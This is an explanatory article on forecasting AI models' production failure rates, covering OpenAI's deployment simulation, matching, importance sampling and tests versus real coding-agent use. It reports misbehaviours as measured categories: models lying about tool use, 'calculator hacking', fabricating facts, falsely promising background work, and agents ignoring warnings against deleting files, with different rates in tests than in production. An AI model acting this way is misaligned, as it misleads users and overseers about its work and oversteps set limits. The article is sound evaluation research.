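Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release.

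They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each failure rate will stay the same as in the previous deployment. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. Because those prompts come from past failures, the failure rates on them are far too high to serve as forecasts, so for each kind of failure the researchers fitted

log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts and q is its rate in production. They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's test result. That is two unknowns from three data points, so the fit can easily go wrong.

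The easiest thing to forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Among 13 comparable cases in which the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Part of the gap comes from the extremism category. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts couldn't detect changes in that category. It predicted no change at all three releases, and the researchers counted each as a miss. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 out of 10. Still, production rates for extremism changed by factors of 17.9, 2.5 and 5.6, and the simulation got the direction right each time.

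The rates themselves were harder to predict. Across the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 assistant turns:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.4 in production | Simulation | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Challenging Prompts |
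|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | None |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | None |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | None |

Across 60 category-deployment pairs, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because common failures tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

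In the planned statistical test, the simulation showed no overall advantage over reusing the previous rates. The test scored each forecast by how improbable the observed number of failures was under that forecast. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Most of the score came from common failures. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and better by almost as much on lying about tools. These two differences nearly cancelled, so calculator hacking accounted for most of the overall difference.

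Williams and colleagues explain that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so the old rates were hard to beat as predictions. The simulation came closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody can identify those 11 categories before release, so a developer who sees a forecast of a sharp rise still has to decide whether to believe it.

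The simulation beat the Challenging Prompts estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers had corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory. Neither this comparison nor the one with the fitted line tests matching, because Challenging Prompts are an extreme form of hand-picking and the fitted line uses no covariates.

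The audit for new kinds of failure has succeeded once. GPT-5.1 had begun using its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. When the researchers later audited a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, they found that the audit would have caught this before release. For GPT-5.4, they found no new kinds of failure in production. In 700,000 turns, a failure that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 should appear about 20 times, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit detects any failure that appears at least ten times, but success with one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for that.

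### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was about 21 times as common in production as the simulation had predicted. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on openings from its own traffic. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for its failure rate on openings from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its rate on openings from its own, and r(5.4) for its rate in production. Then

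r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right is the error from using an earlier model's conversations. The second is the error from the simulated environment, since the model and the source of the openings are the same and only the environment differs. The two errors can offset each other, for example when one doubles the estimate and the other halves it.

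The different openings alone would have caused errors of a factor of at most about 2.5. The largest errors came from the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate responses and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search may return different results a month later.

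An evaluation of hand-picked prompts in the same environment would have had this problem too, and matching would not have removed it. The error from the openings is the better guide to how much error comes from randomly sampling old traffic, at least when the two models are in the same product and a few months apart.

Coding agents are harder to simulate, since one session can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

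A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had all of it. A more capable judge might still find differences. But when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, OpenAI found misbehaviour rates roughly within the error bars of the real rates.

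### What a random sample still assumes

The best argument for simulation before release is that it requires fewer assumptions than matching. Simulation requires that the old model's traffic resemble the new model's, that the environment be realistic, and that the grader be accurate. A matched estimate that uses the old traffic as its reference sample requires all of this, plus ignorability and overlap.

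A sample of real traffic still represents only the traffic from which the evaluator drew it. The conversations that Williams and colleagues excluded, such as those in ChatGPT Enterprise or with attachments, had no chance of being selected, so weighting the sample can't correct for their absence. If they made up 30% of all traffic and the rest failed at 0.235%, then without further assumptions the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.16% to 30.16%. A developer can avoid this problem by limiting the claim to the traffic it sampled, or by sampling the missing traffic separately where it has permission.

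Traffic also changes between the sample and the release. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used conversations that ended by 31 January 2026, while the check on those forecasts covered two weeks in March. The researchers sampled a long period for wider coverage, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. They warn that a sudden change in what a model can do, such as a new tool, could change people's prompts more than any shift in their data.

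Replaying a single turn can miss harms that build up over a conversation, because the new model responds to a conversation that the old model helped write and the simulation stops before the user can reply. A model that would gradually encourage someone's delusions over twenty turns might do little wrong in a single response continuing an older, more cautious model's conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but they tested only one model series.

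Grader error is easy to overlook here because the same grader produces both the forecast and the check. If it missed half of all failures before and after release, the forecast could match the measured production rate exactly, and both would be half the true rate. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them by reversing the formula for measured rates given earlier:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

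In the earlier example, this correction turns the measured 0.69% back into the true 0.2%. But if the evaluator had estimated the false-alarm rate as 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.31%, and at 0.6% it would be 0.09%. For rare failures, the evaluator may learn more from checking the grader than from grading more turns.

The strongest practical objection to sampling real traffic is that only the developer has the logs. An outside auditor who can't replay them may have to rely on matching or on public chats, which gave less accurate forecasts when OpenAI tried them. The developer could run the simulation for the auditor, but the auditor would then have to trust the developer's sampling.

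### Drawing suspicious turns more often

A uniform sample wastes most of its grading on harmless turns when failures are rare. The evaluator can instead draw suspicious turns more often, as long as every turn has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If πᵢ is turn i's chance, N is the number of turns in the traffic, and Yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ,

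with the sum running over the sampled turns. A turn with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten turns when the evaluator draws it and as none the other nine times, so on average it counts once. This is true of every turn, so the estimate has no selection bias, however poor the evaluator's idea of what looks suspicious.

Suppose the invented chatbot also has a much rarer failure, which occurs on 500 of 10 million turns, or 5 per 100,000. A classifier flags 100,000 turns as suspicious, including 450 of the 500 failures. The evaluator can grade 20,000 turns and draws 10,000 from the flagged turns and 10,000 from the rest.

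| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the traffic | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Failures in the traffic | 450 | 50 |
| Turns graded | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 10 | 1 in 990 |
| Expected failures in the sample | 45 | 0.05 |
| Expected failures after weighting | 450 | 50 |

The raw failure rate in this sample is about 0.225%, or 45 times the true rate, but the weighted estimate equals the true rate on average. A uniform sample of 20,000 turns would contain one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. Its standard error would be 5 per 100,000, as large as the rate itself. The unequal sample's standard error is 2.3 per 100,000, and matching it would take about 93,000 uniformly drawn turns.

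Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 failures that the classifier missed. About 95% of the time, the sample contains none of them and the estimate is around 4.5 per 100,000. If the sample contains one, it counts as 990 failures and raises the estimate to around 14. Finding 45 flagged failures and no others does not justify a narrow interval, because 10,000 unflagged turns without a failure only rule out an unflagged failure rate above roughly 30 per 100,000. Grading fewer flagged turns and more unflagged ones would help somewhat. The best split here, about 4,600 flagged and 15,400 unflagged, lowers the standard error to 2.0 per 100,000.

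The gain from unequal sampling depends on how well the suspicion score predicts failure. OpenAI reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain misaligned behaviour. Those conversations may be a good place to look for new problems, but sampling them more heavily would reduce the variance by at most 3%, because the signal only doubles a small failure rate. In the main example, 20,000 turns sampled using the classifier for hostile wording would give an estimate about as precise as 29,000 turns sampled uniformly at random. The gain is limited because many of the failures are on ordinary prompts.

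Social media companies already measure rare harms this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. In one version, an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A language model then decides whether each sampled item breaks the rule, and the estimator divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection.

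For three kinds of violation, the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. When the risk scores become less accurate, the intervals tend to widen but the estimates stay unbiased. When Dobi and colleagues update the scoring model, they check this by confirming that the old and new scores give the same estimate within sampling error. They also found that changes in topics and inconsistent labelling often caused more daily variation than sampling did, and more labels would not have fixed either problem.

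An evaluator can also update the suspicion score as grades come in. OpenAI's LASER, short for Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find what OpenAI calls high-value data for evaluating safety. An evaluator can use data chosen this way to estimate a deployment failure rate only if they record each conversation's chance of selection in every round and never let it reach zero.

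A model trained on the first few hundred grades may make confident but wrong predictions about where failures occur. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which studies how language models label online comments, protects against this by drawing a fixed share of each round uniformly at random. If that share is a fifth, every comment has at least a fifth of the chance of being drawn that it would have in a uniform sample. The variance is then at most about five times that of uniform sampling, however bad the model's predictions are.

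A set of hand-picked hard prompts also contains far more failures than ordinary traffic, but nobody knows each prompt's chance of selection, so the excess can't be corrected. The Challenging Prompts set also excludes any prompt on which no earlier model failed. Suppose its hate prompts were a random sample of the turns on which GPT-5.2 had produced hateful output. Those turns were 17.8 per 100,000 of GPT-5.2's traffic, and GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the test prompts. If GPT-5.4's traffic were similar, such turns would account for only about 1 of its 39 hateful outputs per 100,000, and the other 38 would come from turns that the set could not include.

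### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Rarer failures could still do a lot of harm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would happen about 250 times a day, and a million-turn simulation would probably miss it.

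Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, point out that n random inputs are a poor way to detect events with probability below 1/n. They study importance sampling, in which the evaluator draws inputs from a different distribution that produces the rare event more often, then reweights them. The reweighting follows the same principle as the weights above, and it also works for generated inputs if the evaluator can calculate how likely each one is under both distributions. Nobody can calculate how likely a chatbot's users are to send a given message, so sampling from logs is more practical.

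The evaluator can calculate the probabilities of the model's responses, unlike those of real prompts. A model may fail on the same prompt once in 10,000 tries, and the deployment failure rate is the average of these small probabilities over the traffic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates the probability for a single prompt by importance sampling, using a version of the model made unsafe so that it gives harmful responses more often. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. Pernice and Aranguri, in *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, report needing 30 times fewer responses on a small model, Qwen 3 4B, by interpolating between it and a less safe variant. Both methods reduce the number of responses needed to measure failure on the prompts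 an evaluator has, but the evaluator still needs a random sample of real prompts to estimate the deployment failure rate.

Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst prompts in a test to the worst prompts in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), from Anthropic, begins with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it responds to that query. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. If Q(n) is the level that about one query in n exceeds, the paper finds that its logarithm follows a power law, which we can write as

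−log Q(n) ≈ a × n^(−b).

The evaluator estimates a and b from a test of manageable size, then uses the formula for a much larger n. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 10,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. When n grows a hundredfold, −log Q (in base 10) falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Another hundredfold increase would reduce it by a quarter again, to 2.25. The evaluator would therefore forecast that one query in a million has an elicitation probability above about 1 in 180.

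The forecast relies on the power law continuing beyond the range of the test, and on the test queries coming from the same distribution as deployment queries. If testers wrote the queries by hand, the forecast describes the worst of a million queries that the same testers might write. Matching can't easily correct this, because the most extreme queries are the least likely to have close neighbours. A random sample of real traffic is a better starting point, but the forecast still can't account for jailbreaks that users invent and share after release.

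## Do the recorded covariates capture what drives failure?

Supporters of matching expect prompts with the same recorded covariates to fail at about the same rate wherever they came from, while critics expect some unrecorded feature to make the rates differ. The evaluation's own data cannot settle this, but a later measurement of the true rate can. Economists and pollsters have compared adjusted estimates with known answers for decades, and OpenAI has made a similar comparison for AI models using public chats.

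### Past earnings and the job-training dispute

The National Supported Work programme gave up to a year of training to Americans who had great difficulty finding jobs, including women on welfare, former prisoners and former drug addicts. Its evaluators randomly assigned about half of some 6,600 participants to a control group, so the difference between the two groups' later earnings reliably measured the programme's effect. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and tried to recover the same estimate using economists' usual statistical adjustments.

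To estimate what the trainees would have earned without training, LaLonde had to use people outside the program with similar recorded characteristics. An evaluator similarly estimates failures in traffic from test prompts that resemble it. Economists call the ignorability assumption unconfoundedness.

LaLonde's adjustments mostly failed. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reports that, with the experimental data, the programme's estimated effect on 1978 earnings was about $886 for men and $851 for women, whichever of seven regression models LaLonde used. With the survey data, the same models gave widely varying estimates, many of them large and negative, and the standard errors were too modest to indicate a problem. The male trainees were very different from the surveyed men to begin with. They had earned about $3,000 in 1975, against about $14,000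 and $19,000 for the men in the two surveys.

In 1999 two other economists, Dehejia and Wahba, reported much better results from matching on the propensity score. They used only men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which gave them two years of pre-programme earnings. They also discarded survey members who resembled none of the trainees. Their estimates came close to the experimental effect, which was $1,794 for the men with 1974 earnings on record.

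Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, applied matching to data from the same programme and found little evidence that it generally reproduces experimental results. Their estimates depended heavily on which variables they used in the propensity score and which men they included in the sample. Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that the score must be specified separately for each sample, which suggests that variables chosen for one sample may not suit another.

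Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data and found that various modern methods gave similar estimates once the two groups overlapped. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because every method adjusted for the same covariates. Imbens and Xu also ran placebo tests on earnings from before the programme, which the training could not have affected. The results generally did not support unconfoundedness, so the trainees probably differed from similar-looking survey members in some unrecorded way, even in a dataset famous as a success for matching.

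### Variables, methods and recruitment

The job-training dispute concerned the choice of both variables and method. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) tested the two separately, using three Pew Research Center online surveys of more than 10,000 volunteers each. The surveys included 24 questions that also appeared in high-quality government surveys, so the researchers had good estimates of the true answers.

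They adjusted random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 interviews by matching, by propensity weighting and by raking, a simple method that adjusts the weights one variable at a time until the sample has the right proportions. They first used basic demographics (age, sex, race, education and region), then added party, ideology, voter registration and whether people were evangelical Christians. Without any adjustment, the surveys were wrong by 8.4 percentage points on average. After adjustment, the average errors were:

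| Method | Demographics, 2,000 interviews | Demographics, 8,000 interviews | Political variables added, 2,000 interviews | Political variables added, 8,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raking | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weighting | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Matching | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

Adding the political variables to raking reduced the error by 1.4 points, while no other method beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Matching did badly with 2,000 interviews because each of the 1,500 people in the target sample needed a different match, so the researchers could discard only 500 interviews. The best result removed only about 30% of the original error.

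With raking on all the variables, increasing the number of interviews from 2,000 to 8,000 cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points because the extra interviews brought in more of the same kinds of people. Mercer and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to characteristics that even the longer list of variables missed.

The political variables helped most on questions closely related to them. Before adjustment, the surveys overstated turnout in the 2014 election by 32 points, partly because registered voters were more likely to take the surveys. Adjusting for registration and the other variables reduced the error to 17 points. Some of the remaining error may come from people who falsely claimed to have voted, which weighting can't correct.

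On questions about money, adjustment made the estimates worse. The volunteers were poorer than the public but also better educated. Giving less weight to well-educated people corrected the education imbalance but made the sample even poorer. The same could happen with prompts. Suppose a test set has too many long conversations and too few that use tools, and the model fails more often on both. The two imbalances partly cancel in the raw failure rate, so matching on length alone could move the estimate further from the truth.

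Surveys of Covid-19 vaccination provide a harsher example. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose. These were the errors in mid-May 2021:

| Survey | Usual sample size | Error | Weighting variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high | Age, gender, state and some other attributes |
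| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points too high | Age, sex, state, education, race and household size |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points too high | Age, gender, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income and, in some waves, party |

The official counts could be wrong too. If they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error would be between 14 and 20 points. In April, its 250,000 weekly responses were equivalent to fewer than ten random ones by Meng's measure of effective sample size. The intervals from the much smaller Axios–Ipsos survey contained the official rate in 10 of 11 waves. But two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official rate, so being small did not guarantee accuracy.

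Missing covariates explain part of these errors. The Facebook survey did not weight on education. People with no more than a high school education, who were less likely to have had the vaccine, made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. The Census survey did weight on education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political party and rural residence may have contributed, since neither large survey adjusted for them.

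To measure how much the weighting variables alone could explain, they also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender. Its error grew by 1 point, to 2 points above the official rate, when the Facebook survey was 11 points too high. The longer list of variables therefore explained only a small part of the smaller survey's advantage, and its recruitment probably explained the rest. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and given tablets and internet access to people who had none.

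The errors also grew over time. In January 2021 all three surveys were within a few points of the official rate, so an analyst who assumed the large surveys' errors would stay the same would have been badly wrong by May. A developer who uses the error from one release to correct the forecast for the next takes a similar risk.

### How well public chats predict production

OpenAI has tested how well one non-random set of prompts, WildChat, predicts its models' failure rates. WildChat contains conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random, replayed them with recent models as in deployment simulation, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT traffic.

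In Williams and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production traffic. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

The blog post by Sheahan and Carroll adds two models, o3 and GPT-5, and covers 19 kinds of failure. In this larger set, 95% of WildChat forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, a factor of about 11. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, forecasts within this range would run from about 0.9 to 110 per 100,000. The correlation between forecasts and production rates was 0.65.

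The post's figures look worse than the paper's, partly because they measure different things. An average error of 2.44 is compatible with some errors of ten or more, and the 95% figure describes nearly the worst errors. The post also says that adding models changed some of the numbers. In the misalignment categories, which exclude disallowed content such as hate, the average error was 2.5 in the paper and 3.6 in the post. The post reports WildChat errors 1.86 times as large as those from replaying a model's own traffic, while the paper's ratio of 1.75 compares WildChat errors with those from replaying earlier models' traffic.

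Estimates from WildChat were less accurate for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic use, in which a model works through a long task with tools. These include lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background. The post says that "raw multiplicative errors" were about 37 times larger in these categories than in the rest, but does not define "raw". That figure can't be on the same scale as the average error of 3.6, which covers eight misalignment categories, including these six. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so if the average weights all eight equally, the six can average at most about 4.5.

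The six categories also did significantly worse on a version of the score from the planned test of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, but that score gives common failures more weight, which makes it hard to compare categories. Together, the results are good evidence that WildChat predicts agentic failures less well, but not that it does so by a factor of 37. The weakness is unsurprising because about 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% were just a greeting. One exception among the agentic failures was GPT-5.1 using its browser as a calculator, which happened about as often on WildChat as in production.

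None of these forecasts used matching. The researchers sampled WildChat at random, so a greeting was as likely to be selected as a long technical conversation, regardless of how common each is in current traffic. The errors show how inaccurate the forecasts were before any adjustment for covariates, but they are not direct evidence of whether an adjustment would work.

If matching made WildChat resemble recent traffic perfectly, the average error of its forecasts would probably fall from a factor of 2.44 to about 1.75, which was the error of forecasts made from production traffic. Most of that remaining error came from problems that matching would not address, such as differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A partial correction would reduce the error less, and the improvement might be hard to detect over a few releases.

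Matching would have to correct much more in hand-picked sets such as the Challenging Prompts than in volunteered chats, so a good result on volunteered chats would be weak evidence that it could correct a hand-picked set.

An outside auditor using WildChat would usually have to grade responses without seeing the model's private reasoning. In the post, grading this way raised the average error in the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise without the reasoning, roughly tripled.

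Public chats may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating rates. Across 18 categories, the models' ranking on WildChat had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in production. Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial test conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. That comparison used no production data, so it doesn't show whether either ranking matches production. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up, more than the rare, dangerous behaviour that Petri targets.

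### What to record about a prompt

A language model responds only to its input, which consists of the user's messages, the earlier conversation, the product's instructions and any tool results. This makes prompts easier to match than people, because a pollster can never record everything about a person that affects the answer. Without a setting effect, two identical inputs have the same chance of failure, whoever sent them.

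If X were the entire input, ignorability would hold automatically, but overlap would fail because almost no real conversation appears word for word in a test set. The evaluator therefore has to match on a shorter description, and ignorability can fail because of what that description omits. For example, user intent isn't itself part of the input, but hostile users tend to ask for different details and word their requests differently, which a label such as "sensitive" doesn't capture.

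These are some of the features an evaluator might record:

| Feature | Why failure might depend on it | Difficulty in recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Hostile users may ask for more dangerous details or try to get round a refusal | The evaluator can only infer it from wording and behaviour |
| Tool access | Some failures, such as inventing search results, mostly occur when tools are available | Easy to log, but many test sets include no tools |
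| Conversation history | A user may rephrase a refused request or build up to it slowly | Transcripts contain it, but many test prompts have no history |
| User type | Children, programmers and doctors ask for different things | It may require account data, and a hand-written prompt has no real user |
| An earlier model's response | A prompt that one model handled badly may also be hard for the next | The evaluator has to run the earlier model on the test prompts |

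Privacy limits which covariates a company can use. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information, including account-linked identifiers, from conversations before using them, so they could not have matched on a user's past behaviour. If its privacy rules allowed, a company could attach a coarse label, such as "new account" or "previously warned", before removing the identifiers. In a table for an outside auditor, the company might have to merge the rarest combinations of features to protect users, even though some of those combinations may have the highest failure rates.

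For tool access, the main problem is overlap. No weighting of WildChat can supply the long sessions with tools that it lacks.

The previous model's response is the closest equivalent to the trainees' past earnings. In the invented example, the previous model refused 60% of hostile sensitive prompts and 10% of other sensitive prompts. If those refusals are unrelated to the new model's failures within each kind of prompt, matching on topic and on whether the previous model refused would lower the estimate from 0.64% to 0.53%. Adding the classifier's flag for hostile wording would lower it to 0.40%, which is still 1.7 times the true rate because the two features together identify intent imperfectly.

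An evaluator who matches on the previous model's refusals can no longer use them as a placebo outcome. With logs from two earlier models, the evaluator could match on one model's refusals and test the result on the other's. Economists can do the same with two years of past earnings.

### The danger of matching on the new response

Features of the new model's response, such as its length or whether it is a refusal, often predict failure better than any feature of the prompt. Matching on these response features is dangerous because they are part of what the evaluator is trying to forecast. Imbens and Xu repeat a long-standing warning in economics against adjusting for variables that the treatment may have changed.

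Suppose users often ask about a certain drug, and the testers have a representative sample of their questions. The old model refused 90% of these questions. The new model refuses only 50%, and 20% of its answers are harmful, so its failure rate is 10%. Matching on topic alone gives the correct rate. Now suppose the evaluator also matches on refusal, using the old model's logs to determine which questions in the traffic were refused. The evaluator then matches 90% of the traffic to refusals, which never fail, and 10% to answers, which fail 20% of the time, so the estimate falls to 2%.

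The evaluator has in effect assumed that the new model refuses as often as the old one, which hides the change that made it less safe. Recording the old model's response to both the traffic and the test prompts avoids this, because the new model cannot affect the old model's responses. If the evaluator already has the new model's responses to real traffic, grading a random sample of them is simpler than matching.

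The same mistake can happen by accident. A topic classifier or an embedding model applied to whole conversations may take in the final response as well as the prompt. The evaluator should remove the final response before calculating any covariate.

### A forecast to check after release

A developer could answer this question for its own product by registering a matched forecast before a release and then checking it against production traffic, as in deployment simulation. It would have to fix the covariates, the matching rule and the graders in advance.

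Registering the forecast matters because researchers who reanalysed LaLonde's data could look up the experimental result first. With enough choices of variables and samples, some estimates will be close to the experimental result by chance. A developer could register forecasts from several sets of covariates, as long as it reported all of them.

If the forecast missed, the developer would need to know why. The covariates might be inadequate, but users might also have changed what they asked, or the model might have behaved differently in the test. To separate these causes, the developer could repeat the matching on post-release traffic without changing the rules, and also run the model in the test environment on a random sample of that traffic. Let f be the registered forecast, m the matched estimate for post-release traffic, t the failure rate on that traffic in the test environment, and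 d the rate in production. Then

f/d = (f/m) × (m/t) × (t/d).

The first factor is the error from changes in traffic. The second is the error from matching, including any error caused by missing covariates. The third is the error from differences between the test and real use. In the invented example, the first and third factors are 1 and the second is 2.7.

The production sample has to be large enough to reveal such an error. If the true rate is 0.235%, 20,000 random turns would be plenty to rule out 0.64%. Rarer failures require far more turns. If a failure occurs 5 times per 100,000 turns, around 400,000 turns would contain about 20 cases, enough to show that a forecast was 2.7 times too high.

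The developer would need to repeat the test over several releases and many kinds of failure, because one accurate forecast could depend on the particular variables and sample, as Dehejia and Wahba's success did. It would also need to check whether matching did better than reusing the previous model's rates. Small, steady errors would support the case for matching, while large, erratic ones would suggest that the covariates miss too much, as critics argue.

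OpenAI could start with WildChat, which would take little work because it already has graded responses from five models and production rates to compare them with. It would only need to record features such as topic, language and number of turns for both sets and recalculate the forecasts. The result would be less convincing than a registered forecast because the production rates are already known. But if matching on these features left the average error near 2.44, anyone defending matching would have to explain why it should work better on prompts that testers wrote to make a model fail.

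## Does the model act the same in a test as in real use?

Even if an evaluator found covariates that made ignorability hold for hand-written prompts, the matched rate would still be wrong if the model behaved differently because it was in a test. The two errors can also cancel out, which hides both. In the invented example, unrecorded intent made the matched estimate 2.7 times too high. If the chatbot also failed 2.7 times as often in real use as in tests, the true rate would be 0.64%, the same as the matched estimate.

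OpenAI's finding that some models respect warnings more often in production than in comparable tests comes from a study by two of its researchers.

### Warnings in tests and in coding sessions

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in a test and in production on long agent tasks where the agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. For example, an agent clearing disk space might find a note against deleting a certain folder. According to the news site Infobae, the test was called Respecting Warnings, and the real cases came from de-identified logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models succeeded less often in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

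Hsu and Arnesen define the gap as the difference between performance on an evaluation and on production decisions that "test a comparable distinction". The decisions must be comparable, but the tasks around them can differ. For example, the agent may be able to free the space in one session by deleting something else, while in another it can't finish without touching the folder. Infobae reports that the researchers call the matching approximate. The reliability of the gap's measured size depends on which features the paired cases share, how much two cases can differ and still be accepted as a pair, and how many production cases are matched to each test case.

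Error bars don't show whether a model acts the same in a test as in real use. Suppose a model succeeds on 46% of 500 test cases and 70% of 500 production cases. The standard error of the 24-point gap is about 3 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test cases may have been harder.

### Splitting the gap

In the notation used earlier, Y_e is failure in a test, Y_d is failure in real use, and S is 1 for test cases and 0 for traffic. For cases with covariates x, the gap in failure rates is

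P(Y_e = 1 | X = x, S = 1) − P(Y_d = 1 | X = x, S = 0).

Adding and subtracting P(Y_e = 1 | X = x, S = 0), the rate at which production cases would fail in the test, splits it into

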